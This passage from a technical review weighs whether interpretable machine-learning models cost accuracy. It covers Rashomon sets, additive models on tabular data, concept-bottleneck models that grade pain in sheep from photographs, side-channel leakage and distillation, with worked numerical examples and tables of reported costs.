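Rudin replies that DARPA's chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Interpretability would be hard to measure even in a careful experiment. For linear models, it can be measured by the number of nonzero weights, but *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) calls the general concept hard to define and even harder to quantify.

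Rudin finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, a narrower claim than her paper's title suggests. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, and the most accurate models in the end were sparse. The project did not put the same effort into refining black-box models for comparison, so it shows that readable models helped, but not by how much. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains, and argues only that designers can add some forms of interpretability without losing those gains.

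### Many models that are nearly as good

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) puts the dispute in a form that both sides could accept. A trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The Rashomon set makes "the accurate models" precise:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

F is a class of models, L(f) is the loss of model f, f* is the best model in F, and ε is the extra loss the user will accept. If f* is wrong on 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong on at most 21%.

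A large Rashomon set is likely to contain at least one simple model. Suppose 300 models in a class are simple and scattered through it at random. If the Rashomon set makes up 1% of the class, the probability that it includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. At 0.01%, the probability is 3%. Simple models are not actually scattered at random, so Lesia Semenova, Rudin and a colleague base their argument on the distance between models instead. If every model in the large class has a simple model close to it, a Rashomon set that is wide enough in all directions must contain a simple model.

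Noise enlarges the set. If a random process flips each yes-or-no label with probability ρ, a model with error e on the correct labels has a measured error of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

With ρ = 0.2, errors of 5% and 9% become 23% and 25.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so the weaker model enters the Rashomon set for ε = 3 points. Semenova and colleagues also describe how noise affects the analyst's choice of model class. Noise makes complex models vary more from one sample to the next, so tests on held-out data lead the analyst to choose a simpler class, in which a larger share of models perform almost as well as the best one.

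How far this supports Rudin depends on the source of the noise. Whether someone will be re-arrested is partly a matter of chance, which no model can predict, so the gap between models really is smaller. If the noise comes from clerical errors in the labels, the better model is still four points better on correct labels, but the errors obscure this difference in the test results. Photographs of birds usually contain enough information to identify the species, which may be one reason why gaps are easier to find in bird classification.

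### Three parts of an accuracy gap

A measured gap between two models can have several causes. The loss of a trained model f̂ splits into three parts:

L(f̂) = L(f*) + [L(f_n) − L(f*)] + [L(f̂) − L(f_n)].

Here f* is the best model that the class contains, f_n is the one that best fits the n training examples, and f̂ is the one that training actually found. Subtracting the same expression for a black box gives three differences:

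- **Expression:** what the restricted class cannot represent. This can't favour the restricted model if the black-box class includes everything in the restricted one.
- **Overfitting:** what each model loses by fitting accidents of the sample. This usually favours the restricted model, which has less freedom to fit them.
- **Search:** what training fails to find. This can favour either model.

For example, a hospital might predict a recovery score from ten yes-or-no features, two of which are drugs. Taking both drugs raises the score by one point more than the sum of their separate effects. An additive model has 11 parameters, one per feature and a constant. A flexible model adds a term for each of the 45 pairs of features, for a total of 56 parameters. If half the patients take each drug, independently of the other, the best additive model is off by 0.25 for every patient, so its expression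 error is 0.25² = 0.0625. With a noise variance of 1, least squares adds an overfitting error of about p/n for p parameters and n patients. The search error is zero because a formula gives the best weights.

| Patients | Additive model: 0.0625 + 11/n | Flexible model: 56/n |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.118 | 0.280 |
| 720 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.011 |

The additive model is more accurate only with fewer than 720 patients. A pharmacologist who suspects that the two drugs interact can do better than either model by adding only that interaction to the additive model. The error is then 12/n, or 0.060 with 200 patients, and the model is still easy to read. Rudin reports this kind of improvement from work on the electrical grid.

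Search error is easy to mistake for a loss caused by interpretability. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measured a loss when they rounded their rules only after training. That loss was search error, because the rules could express the same things under either training method.

### Additive models on tables of data

Rudin's claim is easiest to test on tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After tuning all the models, which took 68,500 runs, it concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. Additive models therefore don't predict less accurately on every dataset, though they may on some.

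Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, collected 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same real data, 430 datasets in all. By the papers' own conclusions, the network was better on 27% of datasets, the additive model on 19%, and the two were equal on 9%. The papers gave no clear verdict on the rest. Doohan and colleagues therefore also analysed the reported scores and found no consistent winner, but networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, as in the hospital example.

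Most of these comparisons involved little data and small networks. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven features. For 70% of the datasets where the papers reported the number of hidden layers, the network had only one. The review is good evidence about the models applied scientists were using, but weaker evidence about what the best black boxes can do.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the kind of interpretable model. On one economic dataset with 1,049 rows, *GAMI-Net* (2020) reports an error of 0.22 for an additive network with some pairwise terms, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary network, 0.25 for XGBoost and 0.90 for a linear model. Testing only the linear model would have suggested that interpretability greatly reduces accuracy.

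In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found the same in a larger comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines, which build additive curves out of small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, clearly beat linear models. For yes-or-no predictions, most methods performed similarly, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would do best. The study included no black-box models, so its results can help with choosing an interpretable model but do not measure how much accuracy is lost by using one instead of a black box.

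Meanwhile, black-box models have improved. Tabular foundation models are networks that developers train on many tables before applying them to new ones. According to *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, they are now the best first choice for classification on tables with fewer than about 44,000 rows and few categorical features. Additive models used to be most competitive on small tables, so a tie with boosted trees or a small network there no longer shows that interpretability can be had without losing accuracy.

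### Measuring pain in sheep

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, measured how a concept layer affects predictive performance in networks trained to grade pain from photographs of sheep's faces. Veterinary experts grade this pain with a scale that lists signs such as rotated ears and partly closed eyes, so the concepts were already defined. The data included 334 sheep without pain, 126 in moderate pain and 24 in severe pain.

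A program that always answers "no pain" would be right 69% of the time on these images, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The program that always answers "no pain" has a kappa of 0.

| Model | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network without explanations | 0.609 | 83.1% |
| Network with attention to descriptions of the signs | 0.578 | 81.4% |
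| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 | 80.4% |

The bottleneck scored 0.054 lower than the attention model and 0.085 lower than the network that gave no explanations. These differences are about as large as the variation between the five test rounds, so the size of the loss in performance is uncertain.

The attention model lost only 0.03 in predictive performance, but removing a whole description changed its logits by about 0.0001, so its explanations had practically no connection with its predictions. The bottleneck model's concepts do determine its predictions, because its last layer receives nothing else.

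Concept accuracy was a misleading measure of whether the concepts match their names. The bottleneck named the right state for 80.1% of facial regions, less than the 86.9% that always naming the most common state would score. But this comparison understates the model, which detected 52.5% of rotated ears even though only 9.1% of ears are rotated. Always naming the most common state would detect none. Averaged over the states with enough examples, the model's detection rate was 56.3%, compared with 42.9% for the constant answer.

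When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained the same architecture without concept labels, kappa stayed at 0.528 while concept accuracy fell to 10.9%. Someone checking only the pain scores would not have noticed that the concepts were meaningless. In another version, they stopped the regions of the face from exchanging information, so that a score for the eyes depended only on the eyes. Concept accuracy rose to 91.1%, but kappa fell to 0.446. The loss in predictive performance from a concept layer therefore depends on how strictly each concept has to describe its own part of the face.

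Mislabeling a sign can improve a model's prediction while making its explanation false. For example, the most severe nose shape occurs only once in the whole collection, but in a sample of 12 images the model assigned it to six of 11 noses, all of them relaxed. The model then used this label as evidence against pain, because the score for that shape had come to detect something common in healthy sheep.

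### Buying accuracy back

Designers have several ways to recover the lost accuracy, and each addresses a different part of the gap.

Concept embeddings widen the concept layer. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's score c:

v = c v⁺ + (1 − c) v⁻.

Suppose the score for "black crown" is 0.8, v⁺ is (2, 1) and v⁻ is (−1, 3). The mixture is then (1.4, 1.4). A second network predicts the label from the mixtures for all the concepts. A bird watcher can still correct the score, and setting it to 1 changes the mixture to (2, 1). But both vectors come from the image, so they can carry details that the name "black crown" does not cover, which reduces the expression gap.

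Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, therefore treat concept embeddings as one kind of side channel. Simpler designs pass a few unnamed numbers to the last layer beside the concept scores. To measure how much a model relies on such a channel, Debot and Marra run it twice on each input. The second time, they replace the contents of the channel with a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. The side-channel independence score is the share of inputs on which both runs give the same label:

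SIS = (1/N) Σ_i [y_i = ȳ_i],

where y_i is the normal prediction for input i, ȳ_i is the prediction without the channel's information, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if not. A score of 0.6 means that 40% of the labels change when the channel carries no information about the image.

Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts contained all the information needed. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two runs. In one test, a model used attributes such as grey hair to judge whether faces looked young in 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights in the last layer belonged to unnamed numbers from the side channel. With it, the large weights belonged to named attributes, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so the attributes could replace nearly all of what the side channel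 had contributed.

A model may rely on its side channel even when the named concepts determine the label. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum of the concepts can't compute this, so a model with a linear last layer learns to send "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" through the side channel, and its prediction then depends on unnamed numbers. On sums of handwritten digits, models of this kind were either accurate and wholly dependent on the channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Replacing the last layer of a related model with rules from a decision tree gave nearly perfect accuracy and nearly perfect independence from the channel, so a more expressive last step was the better remedy there.

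Distillation, which Frosst and Hinton used for their soft tree, does not change the model's structure. Tapli and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier on the image network's output, then train the last layer of a concept model to match both the true labels and the classifier's predictions. They divide the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax. If the classifier gives three species logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 1, but 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 2. The softer probabilities at T = 2 contain more information about which species resemble each other.

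Distillation can reduce the losses from overfitting and search, but not from limited expressiveness, because the concept model still can't represent anything new. The soft tree, for example, improved but remained well behind the network it was distilled from. Distillation doesn't let information bypass the concepts, but it does reward the last layer for using whatever information the concept scores contain, including leaked information.

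A model can therefore close the accuracy gap in a bad way, by departing from what its concepts mean. Panousis and Marcos call a model's capacity to improve its predictions like this "flexibility", and their bird model with CLIP's scores is an example.

### Reported costs by format

The table gives one or two published comparisons for each format. Differences are in percentage points of accuracy unless otherwise noted, and a minus sign means the explaining model did worse.

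| Format | System and year | Baseline | Task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted rules | NeuroRule, 2026 | the network it imitates | three medical tables, typical patients | −5.3 to +0.5 |
| Built-in rules | FLARE with about 33 rules, 2026 | CatBoost | CC18 tables | −4.8 (macro-F1) |
| Logic program | DeepProbLog, 2019 | ordinary network | sums of two digits, 30,000 pairs | +3.7 |
| Concepts | Koh and colleagues, 2020 | standard network | bird species | −2.4 |
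| Concepts | Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026 | network without explanations | pain in sheep | −0.085 (kappa) |
| Selected words | selector with third network, 2019 | classifier that reads the full text | beer reviews | −4.1 |
| Written justification | e-SNLI, text before label, 2018 | label before text | pairs of sentences | −2.3 |
| Curves | neural additive model, 2020 | unrestricted network | house prices | 14% larger error |
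| Exact heat maps | B-cos networks, 2023 | ordinary versions | ImageNet | −10.3 to −0.1 |
| Prototypes | ProtoPNet, 2018 | same networks without prototypes | bird species | −3.5 to +2.9 |
| Language model with concepts | Steerling-8B, 2026 | average of similar-sized models, 2023–2025 | seven general tests | about −6 |

The tasks and baselines differ too much between rows to rank the explanation formats by their effect on accuracy. For example, DeepProbLog was given the rules of addition, and Steerling-8B was compared with models trained using far more computation.

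Percentage points can also make a loss look smaller than it is. Frosst and Hinton's tree was 2.5 points less accurate than its teacher on digits, but it made about four times as many errors (3.24% against 0.79%). Koh and colleagues' model lost nearly the same number of points on birds, which meant 14% more errors.

### Costs that accuracy leaves out

Concept models need labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. The sheep study had 1,941 labelled facial regions, but one of the most important signs appeared only once. A developer who wants a concept for a rare symptom has to find enough patients who have it, which can be harder than finding enough with the disease. Generated labels avoid this work but may not match the concepts they name.

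Training can also take longer, which Billa and colleagues call an interpretability tax. They found that methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train than standard ones. They had to cap the time for symbolic regression, so its results may understate what it can do. The extreme case is OpenAI's weight-sparse language models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. This extra computation is hidden when models of equal ability are compared, but it would show up as a large loss of accuracy if both kinds of model were given the same amount of computation.

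In use, an interpretable model can be the better choice. Sufficient subset training, for example, produces explanations far faster than the post-hoc methods it was compared with. Simple models also need less input. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting re-arrest, requires more than 130 factors, and that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes is equally accurate. Fewer inputs leave fewer chances for data-entry mistakes, an advantage that a test on clean data would not show. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 2% of forms with two entries.
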